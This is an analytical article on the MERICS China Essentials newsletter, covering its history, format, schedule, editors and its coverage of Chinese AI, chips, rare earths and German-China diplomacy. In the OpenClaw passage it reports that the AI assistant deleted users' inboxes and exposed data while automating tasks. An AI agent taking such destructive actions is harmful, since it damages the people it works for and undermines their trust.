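# MERICS China Essentials: the Mercator Institute's newsletter on Chinese politics, economy and technology

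## From China Update to China Essentials: contents, schedule, editors and readers

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a non-profit think tank in Berlin. The foundation Stiftung Mercator set it up in 2013, and MERICS calls itself Europe's largest think tank focused on China. Its analysts work on Chinese politics, the economy, technology and foreign relations, and they write for several regular publications as well as longer reports. MERICS China Essentials is the most general of these publications. It is a newsletter in English and German, usually eight to thirteen pages long, that covers a few recent developments in China, each with a short judgement by a MERICS analyst. It has had its present name since April 2020. Before that, MERICS sent out a similar newsletter called China Update.

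### China Update

Number 13 of MERICS's *China Update* (2019) is typical of the older newsletter. It is eight pages long and covers a fixed period, 30 August to 12 September 2019, printed next to the issue number at the top of the first page. "Metrix", a single number with a few sentences of explanation, appears below the table of contents. In this issue, the number was the Chinese team's final place, out of 32, at the basketball world cup that China had just hosted.

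The "Topic of the week" follows, with two articles on strained relations between China and Germany. Three regular sections come next. "China and the World" covers China's backing for Pakistan in the dispute over Kashmir and an upcoming round of Communist Party discipline inspections at the foreign ministry and other institutions. "Politics, Society and Media" covers a privacy row over a face-swapping app. "Economy, Finance and Technology" covers the central bank's third cut that year to banks' required reserves and a speech on basic research by Li Keqiang, then premier. Each section ends with "News in brief", a list of headlines that link to press reports. The three lists contain eleven headlines in total. The issue ends with a profile of Jack Ma, who had stepped down as chair of the internet company Alibaba two days before publication.

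The articles have no bylines, and the links to sources are in the running text. The institute's own analysts appear mostly in lines that begin "MERICS analysis". Some of these lines contain a quotation about the event, but the one in the Kashmir article only links to an older MERICS page on Chinese infrastructure projects in Pakistan.

A notice at the end states that the newsletter is "based solely on freely available media reports", that it does not necessarily endorse the opinions in them, and that it cannot vouch for their sources. Much of China Update was a press review, as this wording suggests, but not all of it. The article on bank reserves, for example, forecasts without crediting any outlet that the cut would be enough for China to meet its growth target but would push up debt relative to the size of the economy. The only editor the issue identifies is Claudia Wessling, who is named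 above the notice as having editorial responsibility.

### The change of name in April 2020

The last known China Update is number 7 of MERICS's *China Update* (2020), which covers 26 March to 9 April. The first known China Essentials is MERICS's *Hong Kong arrests bridgebuilders in pro-democracy movement*. Its web page is undated, but the lead article covers arrests on Saturday 18 April 2020 and mentions a Hong Kong government reshuffle the following Wednesday. This suggests it came out on Thursday 23 April, two weeks after the last known China Update, so the new newsletter continued the old one's two-week schedule without a gap.

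Why MERICS changed the name is less clear. Number 7 contains no notice of the new name, and no other announcement is known. MERICS did not relabel its archive either. *China's handling of the corona crisis* (2020), the web version of an issue from that March, still has "China Update 5/2020" under its headline. The best clue is that the format changed at the same time as the name, which looks like a planned relaunch.

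The first China Essentials no longer has the three departments. It has a top story followed by several topics, each divided into "The facts", "What to watch" and "MERICS analysis". A separate section, "Vis-à-vis", carries an interview, in this issue with MERICS's chief economist Max J. Zenglein on the economic damage from the coronavirus lockdown. (The last China Update had also carried a short interview, taken from a podcast.) A review section covers a documentary about coal miners with lung disease. The profile remains, this time of the Wuhan diarist Fang Fang, and the loose headlines now form a "China Digest" at the back. In the web version, two of the topics and the Metrix item are in German under English headings, a sign that the newsletter is produced in two languages.

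Kerstin Lohse-Friedrich, the director of communications, had editorial responsibility for the last China Update. Two weeks later Wessling was managing editor again, and the credits also listed the freelance editors Janet Anderson and Gerrit Wiesmann, Hannah Seidl from the communications staff, and the graphic designer Alexandra Hinrichs.

The same five people produced number 17 of MERICS's *China Essentials* (2021), dated 7 October 2021, still in the three-part format. In an item on that autumn's power cuts, "The facts" reports electricity rationing and factory shutdowns across China's industrial centres. "What to watch" gives four causes: strong foreign demand for Chinese goods, low coal supplies, a market price for coal alongside a regulated price for electricity (so that power stations lose money by running), and the tension between climate and growth targets. Under "MERICS analysis",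 the analyst Jacob Gunter tells European companies to expect more disruption, but says predictions that foreign investment will fall are weak, because Chinese competitors face the same shortages.

This format is useful because a reader in a hurry can find the opinion or skip it. Even then, the labels did not always fit the content. In the power item, "What to watch" explains the past more than it lists things to look out for. The notice about media reports had disappeared by this time, which makes sense because the newsletter now gave its own analysis a fixed place in every topic.

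### An issue taken apart: 26 February 2026

Number 3 of MERICS's *China Essentials* (2026) has thirteen pages. The first page gives the date but no longer states the period covered, and the issue number now appears only in the PDF's file name. Nearly all of the issue is about the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress was about to approve.

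The top story takes up two pages and is signed by Alexander Davey and Katja Drinhausen. It is mostly a preview of the "Two Sessions", which would bring some 2,900 delegates to the Congress, China's legislature, and about 2,100 members to a parallel advisory body. Davey and Drinhausen explain the purpose of the government's annual work report and how ministries and provinces turn the national plan into their own plans, which then guide spending and the assessment of officials. They mainly ask whether real policies and money would back Xi Jinping's call for more domestic demand, because an economy that relies on exports remains vulnerable to American trade pressure. They then list five fields to watch: industry, technology, social policy, China's international role, and the armed forces, including the ability to take Taiwan by force.

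Like almost every item in the newsletter, this one ends with a quotation set apart from the text, with the analyst's name and post. The analyst here is Davey, who co-wrote the article. It is odd to see him quoted in his own article, but the quotation puts the verdict where a skimming reader will see it.

The figure in Metrix is 36 million dollars, the value of the bubble tea that Alibaba gave away in nine hours during a Spring Festival promotion for its AI assistant, Qwen. Orders for the ten million free drinks overloaded the app and overwhelmed tea shops. The source is the South China Morning Post.

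The next four items cover household consumption, the fragmented national market, climate policy and artificial intelligence. They all follow the same pattern, which the climate item illustrates. In its first paragraph, MERICS predicts that the new plan will raise the standing of climate goals, citing a line from the Party leadership's recommendations. The second paragraph qualifies this prediction. China's emissions had been flat or falling slightly since March 2024, but local authorities had approved a record number of coal-fired power plants under the previous plan, and the People's Daily had reported that coal use would not peak until "around 2027". MERICS reads this as deliberate tolerance of coal, partly to delay job losses in mining regions. The item closes with a quotation from the analyst Johanna Krebs about a tension between green ambitions and "the more charcoal-colored reality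 on the ground".

A link headed "More on the topic" follows the quotation. It leads to a MERICS Comment, a longer signed article on the institute's website, and in all four cases the analyst just quoted wrote it. At least two of the four Comments appeared on the same day as the newsletter, going by the dates in *Industrial Policy and Technology*, a list of MERICS publications. The topics are in effect abstracts of the Comments. Davey's quotation in the market item even contains ellipses, as if cut from a longer text. Two paragraphs leave little room for evidence, so readers who want it can look for it in the Comment.

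Each item ends with a list of "Media coverage and sources". The top story and the four topics have fifteen links in total. Ten go to Chinese outlets or authorities, among them the Party journal Qiushi (three times), the news agency Xinhua, the business magazine Caixin and the State Council, China's cabinet. The other five go to Nikkei Asia, the climate website Carbon Brief, the Asia Society and two research groups. This is unusually close to the primary documents for a free newsletter, but seven of the ten Chinese links lead to texts in Chinese, so most European readers will have to rely on the analyst's account of them.

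In "Vis-à-vis", Eva Seiwert, a senior analyst in the foreign relations team, answers four questions about the German chancellor's visit to China that week. The China Digest has five entries, each with a headline, outlet, date and summary of one to three sentences. Topics include a fall of about a third in German car exports to China and a Polish army ban on Chinese vehicles at its bases.

The masthead on the last page lists Wessling, now Director Communications and Publications, as managing editor. Ellen Thalman and Gerrit Wiesmann are freelance editors. The staff editors are Johannes Heller-John, communications manager; Linda Heyer, project manager; and Hannah Seidl, senior communications and publications manager. Alexandra Hinrichs is the graphic designer, and MERICS is the publisher.

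The lead article in the February 2026 issue has a byline, unlike the one in September 2019, and sources now appear in lists rather than in the sentences. Every topic ends with comments from a named analyst, whereas some in 2019 ended with only a link. But the newer issue has a narrower range. It has five headlines, compared with eleven in September 2019 and fourteen in the October 2021 digest, and most of its articles relate to a single subject.

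The less welcome change is that MERICS dropped the three labels some time between October 2021 and February 2026. They showed readers where MERICS meant to stop reporting and start arguing, which readers now have to work out themselves. In the 2026 item on consumption, for example, the headline is already a verdict: "Beijing fixed on hollow promise of support for consumers alongside industry". The unsigned text below it mixes reported fact with forecast, and the closing quotation adds a policy recommendation. None of this is hidden, and the judgements may well be right.

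The format varies between issues. The latest known issue of MERICS's *China Essentials*, number 5 (2026), is dated 26 March. Its German edition has eight pages, no interview and only four digest entries. The lead article, on China's energy security during the Iran war, has no byline, and the issue's three topics are largely unrelated. One covers Premier Li Qiang's plan for a "negative list" of forbidden local subsidies. Gunter, by now head of MERICS's economy and industry programme, thinks it could ease the flood of Chinese exports but expects local officials to look for ways around it. Metrix is at its best in this issue, with a count of how often Five-Year Plans use the term "ethnic minorities". The new plan uses it four times, the previous one 12 times and the one before that 31 times. The masthead now includes Nele Fabian, a senior editor, and no longer lists Seidl.

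MERICS's *China Essentials* also has special issues. Number 17 (2025), "China in 2026", has forecasts arranged by field instead of the top story and topics. The profile still appeared as recently as 30 October 2025, when a portrait of Jiang Jinquan, one of the thinkers behind Xi's programmes, ran just before the digest.

### How often it appears

MERICS describes China Essentials as bi-weekly "on average". Issue numbers restart every January, so dividing the days from 1 January to an issue's publication by its issue number gives a rough check of that average.

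| Issue | Date | Days per issue since 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| China Update 13/2019 | 12 September 2019 | 19.6 |
| China Update 7/2020 | 9 April 2020 | 14.3 |
| China Essentials 17/2021 | 7 October 2021 | 16.5 |
| China Essentials 17/2025 | 27 November 2025 | 19.5 |
| China Essentials 3/2026 | 26 February 2026 | 19.0 |
| China Essentials 5/2026 | 26 March 2026 | 17.0 |

The newsletter came close to appearing every two weeks only in spring 2020. A strict two-week schedule would have produced 23 issues by late November 2025, but MERICS had published only 17.

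The averages slightly understate how often the newsletter usually appears, because they include the holidays. In the autumn of 2025, number 13 came out on 26 September and number 14 twenty days later, on 16 October. Numbers 15, 16 and 17 then followed at intervals of exactly fourteen days, on 30 October, 13 November and 27 November. Numbers 3 and 5 of 2026 are four weeks apart, which again makes two weeks per issue. The newsletter therefore appears every two weeks, nearly always on a Thursday, except during breaks. China Update also came out every two weeks, with breaks. Number 2 of 2020 covers exactly two weeks in January, but the German edition of number 8 of 2019 covers five, from 5 April to 9 May.

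It is hard to establish whether anything changed after March 2026. MERICS's *Trade and Investment*, a list of publications that runs to late July 2026, includes no China Essentials after November 2025. But numbers 3 and 5 of 2026 certainly exist and are missing from the list, so the gap is not evidence that the newsletter stopped.

### Who receives it, and what else MERICS sends out

The MERICS *Frequently Asked Questions* page, as it stood in April 2024, lists China Essentials among the products of a MERICS Membership, a subscription sold only to companies and public bodies, with no student rate. But further down, the page also offers China Essentials by email to anyone who joins a free mailing list.

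Members get China Essentials as part of a package that also includes quarterly trackers, policy memos, monthly calls with analysts, closed events and an online archive, but non-members can get the newsletter on its own. In practice it is a free publication. MERICS's undated *Analysis* page names only two briefs as available to members, MERICS Europe China 360° and MERICS China Industries, and China Essentials is not one of them. The institute also publishes issues on its website, including the February 2026 issue, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan + German Chancellor Merz's visit to China*.

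It is easy to mix up the institute's regular mailings, partly because of their names.

| Publication | What it contains | Frequency | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Essentials | Chinese politics, economy, technology and foreign relations | About every two weeks, with breaks | Free by email; also part of membership |
| MERICS Update | News from the institute | Monthly, as of 2024 | Free by email |
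| MERICS China Industries | Industrial policy and company news | Monthly according to the 2024 page; about quarterly since late 2025 | Members |
| MERICS Europe China 360° | Relations between the EU and China | Monthly, as of 2024 | Members |

MERICS Update is a different newsletter from the old China Update, although in July 2026 the website's sign-up box still had the words "China Update Newsletter" above "MERICS Update".

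The two members' briefs are narrower and more technical than China Essentials. MERICS's *China Industries* (2025), published on 20 November, reviews the period from 12 August to 28 October. It opens with a "Top 5", whose first entry covers government workplans for eight industries. That entry is split into "At a glance" and "MERICS comment", so paying readers still get the separation of fact and opinion that the free newsletter no longer has. Lists of policy news and corporate news follow. The next two issues appeared on 19 February and 13 May 2026, so the brief is roughly quarterly.

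The July 2026 issue of MERICS's *Europe China 360°* has a long analysis, a shorter update, a tracker of diplomatic contacts between Europe and China, a page of trade data and some "short takes". In the analysis, Grzegorz Stec writes about Chinese experts who blame Europe's own weaknesses for the surge in Chinese exports. MERICS lists the issue's reading time on its website as sixteen minutes, compared with eleven for the first China Essentials.

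All of the institute's regular publications are in English, and China Essentials is the only one listed on the 2024 page as also available in German. The two editions come out together. The February 2026 issue, for example, has the same date in both languages. China Update had also appeared in English and German.

The 2024 page doesn't give the number of subscribers or members. MERICS says its work in general is for political decision makers, business, the media and the general public, and China Essentials seems to aim at all four. It explains to newcomers what the National People's Congress does, and it also links to ministry documents in Chinese that are useful only to specialists.

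## Coverage of Chinese AI, chips and US-China technology rivalry

### 2019 to 2024

Technology was a minor subject in China Update. In September 2019, MERICS ran a short item on Zao, an app that put the user's face on an actor in a film scene. Zao came out on 30 August and spread quickly, but users objected to terms that gave the company ownership of whatever they uploaded. Its owner, Momo, backed down within two days, but on 4 September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, still ordered Momo to revise its privacy rules. The item relies on the state broadcaster CGTN, the People's Daily website and the technology site TechNode. No MERICS analyst comments on the case, though the item includes a general warning about deepfakes, which are fake videos or recordings made with machine learning.

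The item on basic research in the same issue has more analysis. China spent about 300 billion dollars on research and development in 2018, almost 2.2 percent of its economic output and more than the EU. Max J. Zenglein and Anna Holzmann of MERICS still called basic research "a weak spot", because a country needs time to build the ability to do it.

Two years later, AI and chips were still marginal. The October 2021 issue of China Essentials has no item on either, only a link to a Caixin report on a three-year plan to regulate algorithms. It does cover Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei finance chief whom Canada had arrested in 2018 and who had just gone free after admitting that she concealed the company's dealings with Iran. MERICS argued that this admission and the politics around the case "prove the depth of Huawei's links" with the Communist Party, and therefore the danger of using its equipment.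 This doesn't follow, because the admission is evidence about sanctions on Iran. Beijing's efforts to free Meng are better evidence of a link to the Party, but they show nothing about the equipment.

The newsletter again had no AI topic in February 2024. A digest entry from Nikkei quotes a US official saying that US export curbs would not extend to older types of chip. MERICS still described the US controls as narrow in October 2025. The longer technology item is about I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose internal files had appeared online. Antonia Hmaidi, who writes on semiconductors and hacking, concluded from the files that companies compete for low-value spying contracts from local security bureaus. The item is well sourced, with links to both the leaked files and press reports.

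As far as the archive shows, AI first became a top story in MERICS's *US-China AI competition + Deng Xiaoping's 120th birthday + South China Sea*, published on 29 August 2024. It starts from two opinion pieces from that July. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led group of democracies to keep control of the most advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta gave away its Llama models, argued that China would exploit American models anyway and that openness was America's main advantage. The ENFORCE Act, a bill then in Congress, would have let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI models as well as chips. MERICS expected open-source models to be exempt.

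That was a good guess. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, but in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

The article also claims that most Chinese AI models "were built on Meta's own Llama architecture", which is harder to accept. None of the three linked sources is about Chinese models, so readers can't check the claim. It is also ambiguous, because a company can copy a model's design and still train its own version from scratch. This matters for policy because withholding future American models would hurt a company that depends on them much more than one that has only borrowed a published design.

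### Rare earths and Nexperia, October 2025

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in most electronics, from phones to fighter jets. On 9 October 2025 it extended its export controls on them. A week later MERICS made this its top story and explained the new rules by comparing them with American ones.

The United States controls some goods made abroad if they contain enough American parts or were made with American technology. China now claimed similar power over foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths, even when the trade is between two other countries. It also copied the American "US persons" rule, which stops Americans from helping with certain work abroad. The Chinese version covers citizens, residents and companies that do rare-earth work outside China. China's controls were larger in scale because they restricted basic materials that much of modern industry uses,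 whereas Washington had restricted a few advanced products, such as AI chips and the machines that make them.

The article lists no outside sources and links only to the institute's own series on rare earths. But Chatham House's *China's new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025) supports its main point, that the rules reached foreign firms supplying rare earths that came from China or were processed with Chinese technology. MERICS also usefully questioned how Beijing would find the staff to license so much trade. Exports had taken a few months to recover after earlier controls on gallium and germanium.

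Jacob Gunter then warned that governments and companies "should not expect the new export control measures to be negotiated away", because Beijing would gain more by keeping the rules and granting licences to partners who cooperated. Within weeks, China suspended the October rules until November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025). Gunter's forecast was therefore wrong in the short term, since China did trade away the immediate use of the rules.

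Gunter's underlying point held up better, because Beijing kept its leverage. The suspension was temporary and did not cover the first set of controls, from April 2025. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) reported that in May 2026 keeping rare earths flowing was still on the short list of things Washington wanted from the summit. Neither of the November issues of China Essentials mentions the suspension. In the second, Gunter wrote that China would probably "wave its new rare earth controls" at anyone who threatened its economic interests, without adding that the newest ones were on hold.

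The October issue also covers Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government had taken temporary control of Nexperia under a law it had never used, and Beijing had responded by restricting exports from the chipmaker's Chinese unit. Altynay Junusova concluded that majority ownership "no longer guarantees control" for Chinese investors. The headline, "Netherlands seizes China's Nexperia", soon looked too strong. By 27 November the Dutch had suspended the intervention, and MERICS wrote that they had "briefly" taken control.

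A bigger weakness is that the October item places Nexperia in the global race for AI without explaining what the company makes. Nexperia mostly sells simple, cheap components, many of them for cars, not AI processors. Readers learned only from a digest entry in November that European carmakers were in trouble when deliveries stopped.

### The cost of replacing Nvidia, November 2025

The top story of 13 November 2025 covers a Reuters report that China's government was telling state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and that centres less than 30 percent complete would have to remove any they had already installed. MERICS used the words "reportedly" and "allegedly" and noted that no official Chinese source had confirmed the report.

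MERICS was similarly cautious about a warning from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that the company's share of the Chinese market would fall from 95 percent to zero. It called this "likely exaggerated", since Nvidia still had about 54 percent and Washington had approved sales of its H20, a weaker chip designed for China. It also noted that Huang was lobbying for permission to sell more.

The main argument is about the cost of running Chinese chips, which need an estimated 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20 for the same work. (The issue misprints the name as "H2O".) To make up for this, MERICS wrote, "the government" had promised data centres with Chinese chips up to 50 percent off their power bills. But the linked Chinese article's headline, in MERICS's own translation, credits the subsidies to "Guizhou and others", and Guizhou is a province. If provinces were paying, the scheme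 could be as much a contest between local governments for data centres as a national plan. The item on local subsidies in March 2026 shows how different the two can be.

Rebecca Arcesati, who writes on AI and digital policy, argued that the policy did not mean China could do without Nvidia, but showed a commitment to Chinese alternatives "at almost any cost". The point about Nvidia has held up well. The point about cost has held up less well, because a government that wanted Chinese chips at almost any cost would not have let in Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Wendy Chang, who covers Chinese technology companies, wrote about Beijing's decision to accept the H200 in a March 2026 MERICS Comment, *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

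### The AI forecast for 2026

Chang also wrote the technology forecast in MERICS's *China in 2026* (2025), the special issue of 27 November. Chang expected Beijing's AI+ initiative, an August 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy, to help companies make more advanced products and sell them abroad. But Chang also expected European resistance to make exporting AI "an increasingly uphill battle". Germany and Finland were planning tighter limits on Chinese network equipment, and Norwegian authorities had found that their Chinese-made buses could be disabled remotely.

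The forecast has no numbers, so it is hard to prove wrong, but European resistance did grow. Two proposals followed in early 2026: an EU-wide list of high-risk suppliers in January, and a law with "Buy European" clauses and conditions on foreign investment in March. Both were still only proposals when MERICS described them that July in Europe China 360°, its members' brief. (The same brief contains the institute's analysis of Huawei's "Tau Scaling Law", which was not a China Essentials item.)

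There is less evidence that selling abroad became harder. China's exports rose 21.8 percent in dollar terms in January and February 2026, about three times what economists had predicted, according to a Reuters report in the MERICS digest of 12 March. The figure covers all goods, so it is only a rough test of a forecast about AI.

The forecast is weakest on AI models. Chang mentioned open-source models as a possible new export, but every example of resistance involves hardware, which a government can ban from a network or stop at the border. Local-content rules and customs checks can do little to stop the spread of open-source models, because anyone can download the files. In July 2026 the American think tank Brookings published Kyle Chan's article *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*. Two years earlier, the newsletter had described American worries about China using American models.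 By 2026 Washington was also worried about the spread of Chinese ones.

### The 90 percent target

The AI item in the 26 February 2026 issue, "Big AI goals signal Beijing's ambitions – but not necessarily its realism", covers the Party leadership's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan. Under the proposals, AI would bring breakthroughs in fields from machine tools and new materials to humanoid robots, and China would build much more computing infrastructure, "increasingly independent of foreign technology".

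According to MERICS, AI+ would set the tone for this policy, and its goal was to build AI into about nine in ten of the "devices and systems" that companies and the public use by 2030. The State Council document that launched AI+, to which the item links, has a different target. It calls for the adoption rate of new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and similar applications to pass 90 percent by 2030, after passing 70 percent by 2027. (Smart terminals are products such as phones, computers and cars with AI built in, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user.)

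MERICS's reading would require AI in nearly every machine and computer system in the country, including old ones. An adoption rate could instead mean the share of people or companies that use at least one such product, which is much easier to achieve because a single new phone might be enough. The State Council does not define the rate, so officials have plenty of room to declare success. MERICS warned that the target "may prove over-ambitious", but the greater risk may be that China officially meets it and little changes. The item also omits the 2027 target, which would have given readers a much earlier date to check progress.

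Arcesati's own doubts are about economic returns. The leadership hoped AI would help with problems such as an ageing population and climate change, but the economic gains were uncertain, and AI could harm employment and the environment. Arcesati thought the hype and the open questions about how AI spreads "should raise a few skeptical eyebrows". This scepticism is sensible, but the item has almost no evidence for it. The only linked source on returns is an Asia Society article on China's total factor productivity, meaning the growth in output that extra workers and capital don't explain. Its title describes that productivity as "either extremely low or surging past the United States". If economists disagree this much about productivity, they will struggle to measure what AI adds to it.

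The digest in the same issue covers a claim about DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up. A senior Trump administration official said the company had trained its latest model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, which American rules barred from sale to China. MERICS attributes the claim well for such a short entry. The headline includes the word "allegedly", and the text credits Reuters and the official and notes that this could breach export controls "if true". But the story depends entirely on one unnamed official from a government with an interest in stricter enforcement, and the entry includes no response from DeepSeek or Nvidia.

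MERICS did not connect this report with the AI item a few pages earlier, although the two are directly related. If the official was right, one of China's leading AI companies still needed smuggled or otherwise restricted American chips for its best model, and independence from foreign technology was further away than the plan suggested.

### Growth figures and OpenClaw, March 2026

The scepticism was absent from the issue of 12 March, two weeks later. Zheng Shanjie, who heads China's main planning agency, had said that six emerging industries, including semiconductors, aerospace and robots, would grow by more than 10 percent a year and have a combined output of over ten trillion yuan by 2030. AI output would separately exceed ten trillion yuan, which MERICS said implied growth of 60 percent a year.

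Growth of 60 percent a year for five years multiplies output by about 10.5, so AI output in 2025 must have been a little under one trillion yuan. The item doesn't give this starting figure or define the AI sector. Readers need both to judge the target, because a government that wants AI in almost everything could count much of the economy as AI. The headline puts the growth of the six industries and AI at one trillion euros, but the figures in the text imply about 1.6 trillion, including roughly 1.1 trillion from AI.

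Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, another technology analyst, called the targets "an effort to dominate tomorrow's global supply chains" and warned of new dependencies for Europe. Nobody in the item asks whether 60 percent a year is plausible. MERICS had said in its February issue that Beijing's AI goals might be unrealistic, and in its March issue it described them as a threat. Both can be true, since a country can miss its targets and still damage its competitors, but MERICS did not connect the two assessments.

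Chang's item of 26 March describes the craze in China for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that automates tasks such as writing emails and shopping. Hundreds of people queued for a free installation event at Tencent, and the city of Shenzhen announced support for businesses built around the tool. Reports of deleted inboxes and exposed data followed, officials warned against using it on government devices, and a first wave of users uninstalled it.

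Chang suggested in a MERICS item that this "may be a uniquely Chinese phenomenon" and evidence of a strategy that puts applications before breakthroughs. The item contrasts China's quick consumer trials with Silicon Valley's costly search for breakthroughs, but it does not report how popular OpenClaw was in other countries, so it offers little support for the word "uniquely". The case better illustrates Arcesati's doubts from the month before, because it shows that millions of people can take up an AI product quickly, as the State Council wants, and then drop it just as quickly.

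### AI safety

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, for example by testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or would act against its operators' instructions. None of the following nine issues of China Essentials has an item mainly about AI safety.

| Issue | Main item on AI | Closest point to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2021 | None | Link to a report on regulating algorithms |
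| 29 February 2024 | None | None |
| 29 August 2024 | Altman, Zuckerberg and export controls on models | American fears about weapons and cyberattacks |
| 16 October 2025 | None | None |
| 13 November 2025 | Replacing foreign chips | None |
| 27 November 2025 | AI exports in 2026 | Hacking of connected vehicles |
| 26 February 2026 | AI in the Five-Year Plan | Effects on jobs and the environment |
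| 12 March 2026 | Growth targets | Digest entry on OpenClaw's security risks |
| 26 March 2026 | OpenClaw | Data breaches and pressure to regulate |

Six of the nine issues cover AI, and nearly all of that coverage is about industrial policy and competition. The August 2024 issue comes closest to discussing the most serious risks. MERICS reported that policymakers in Washington feared hostile governments might use powerful models to develop weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks. But it presented this fear only as a motive for export controls, and did not discuss whether it was justified or what China was doing about the same danger. In the closing quotation, Arcesati warned that technology companies would "use the China card" to lobby for their preferred policies. The warning is fair, but it leaves readers with the impression that talk of danger is mostly tactical.

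The OpenClaw item is more concrete, because it describes an AI agent that did damage and a government that had to react. The harm, however, was limited to lost emails and leaked data. The nine issues contain nothing on how Chinese companies test their models before release, or on whether Beijing and Washington could work together on AI risks, the subject of another Brookings article in July 2026. These issues are only a sample, and none is later than March 2026. The issue of 10 October 2024, which is outside the sample, had an item on labelling AI-generated content.

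MERICS publishes on AI risk outside the newsletter. Its website has Arcesati's December 2024 profile of the Shanghai AI Lab, whose title describes the lab as "driving both AI safety and development". On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which that year was also a high-level meeting on the global governance of AI. Ten days later, MERICS published Arcesati's Comment *Xi addresses China and the world in rare public speech on AI*. No issue of China Essentials is known to have carried or linked to it, though the newsletter often links to such Comments. Arcesati had also written about Chinese assessments of AI risks for CSIS, an American think tank, in April 2024, so the newsletter could have covered the subject without finding a new author.

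## The European viewpoint and the institute's independence

MERICS openly writes about China from a European viewpoint. According to its entry in the German register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the institute talks to politicians mainly to promote a realistic, fact-based view of China and policy options that fit European interests and values. The entry mentions newsletters as one way of doing this. It also lists six people who represent the institute's interests, including Claudia Wessling, the managing editor of China Essentials.

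European interests are hard to identify because German companies, the German government and the EU often want different things from China. MERICS had to choose between these interests whenever it covered a meeting between German and Chinese leaders.

### Merkel, Scholz and Merz

Angela Merkel's twelfth official visit to China, in September 2019, produced eleven business deals, including an agreement between Airbus and the Chinese company AVIC on producing the A320 in Tianjin. MERICS reported that German business was full of praise, and quoted the head of Siemens, Joe Kaeser, who advised against adding to "the general outrage" when German jobs were at stake.

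MERICS judged the trip by its effect on European unity and was much less impressed. It wrote that European interests "were evidently not at the forefront" and that Merkel had probably disappointed Germany's partners. The evidence for this is thin. Berlin had reportedly refused to let French or other EU representatives join the delegation, and the claim that France saw a threat to European cohesion seems to rest on one article in Le Figaro. Merkel had also pressed for an investment agreement between China and the EU, which was plainly a European interest. MERICS offered Merkel no advice, but it pointed out that she spoke up for Hong Kong's freedoms and was silent on the camps in Xinjiang.

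The criticism was sharper in June 2023, when Premier Li Qiang came to Berlin for government consultations with Olaf Scholz. The two sides started a climate dialogue, German companies signed memorandums with Chinese ministries, and the shipping company Cosco completed a disputed deal with the port of Hamburg. MERICS described the meetings as a success "from China's point of view". Its analyst Barbara Pongratz said that Germany backed de-risking (reducing critical dependence on China without ending trade) when it met its allies, but still seemed to do "business as usual" with Beijing.

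The June 2023 issue also exaggerates Germany's isolation. The top story describes Germany as one of the few European countries that allow Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. Two pages later, another item reports that ten EU countries ban or restrict equipment from Huawei and its competitor ZTE, which leaves a majority of seventeen, including Germany, that do not.

By contrast, Eva Seiwert assessed Friedrich Merz fairly favorably in a February 2026 interview with MERICS, saying that he "largely achieved what was realistically possible on a first visit". He had apparently raised the subjects he meant to, including unfair competition, Ukraine and Taiwan, without a quarrel. The results were modest, as China promised to buy 120 Airbus aircraft but conceded nothing on subsidies or market access. Seiwert credited Merz with restoring regular dialogue, including another round of the government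 consultations that had earned Scholz so much criticism.

This is a lower standard than the one MERICS applied to Merkel. It is partly reasonable, since a first visit is different from a twelfth and China had become harder to influence. But Seiwert measured Merz mainly against Merz's own agenda, and nobody in the interview asked whether other EU governments were satisfied. Neither the 2023 top story nor the 2026 interview mentions human rights, whereas in 2019 MERICS had noticed what Merkel left out.

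The advice, however, had become much more specific. Seiwert wanted Germany to reduce its dependence in critical sectors such as rare earths, batteries and semiconductors, and to keep cooperating elsewhere. He said Berlin should work through the EU, because "real leverage only comes if member states act" together, and companies should find other suppliers and not mistake a friendlier political mood for better business. He added that what helps a firm in the short term may not be good for Germany or Europe. Table.Media's *MERICS director* (2026) reports that the institute's director, Mikko Huotari, had made a similar point a week earlier when he said that Germany's interests as an industrial location were diverging from those of German companies in China. This is the clearest answer MERICS has given on whose interests count, and it puts European economic security ahead of the profits of individual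 German companies.

### A recommendation on trade

The February 2026 item on consumption mixes fact, forecast and advice. MERICS first reports the Party leadership's recommendation that, under the new Five-Year Plan, industry and household demand should strengthen each other. It then predicts that households will gain as little as they did under the last plan. Finally, the analyst Alexander Brown says it is "clear" that the EU should strengthen its trade defence, which mostly means extra tariffs on imports that are subsidised or sold at unfairly low prices.

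The linked documents support the report, and China's record makes the prediction plausible. The recommendation also requires showing that foreign tariffs would push Beijing to do more for its consumers. Alexander Davey makes part of that argument in the next item, where he says that trading partners' concern about Chinese exports gives Beijing a strong incentive to rely less on exports. But MERICS also explains in the consumption item that China's leaders favour industry because they believe it makes the country resilient in great-power competition, and new tariffs could easily confirm that belief.

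In November 2025, MERICS wrote that Chinese export volumes had grown despite American tariffs because other markets bought the goods. This is a good reason for Europe to protect its market, but a weaker reason to expect Beijing to change its policy. Brown may well be right that the EU needs stronger trade defence. But the item doesn't mention the drawbacks, such as higher prices in Europe or Chinese retaliation, even though MERICS had warned three months earlier that Beijing might use its rare-earth controls against European de-risking.

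### Was Brussels sidelined in 2026?

The special issue of November 2025 predicted that Brussels would probably "find itself sidelined in 2026". If the trade truce between the United States and China held and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made further deals, they would settle matters that affected Europe without asking Europeans. If the truce broke down, Europe would be caught between the two countries. Since Europe loses in both scenarios, only the first provides much of a test of the forecast.

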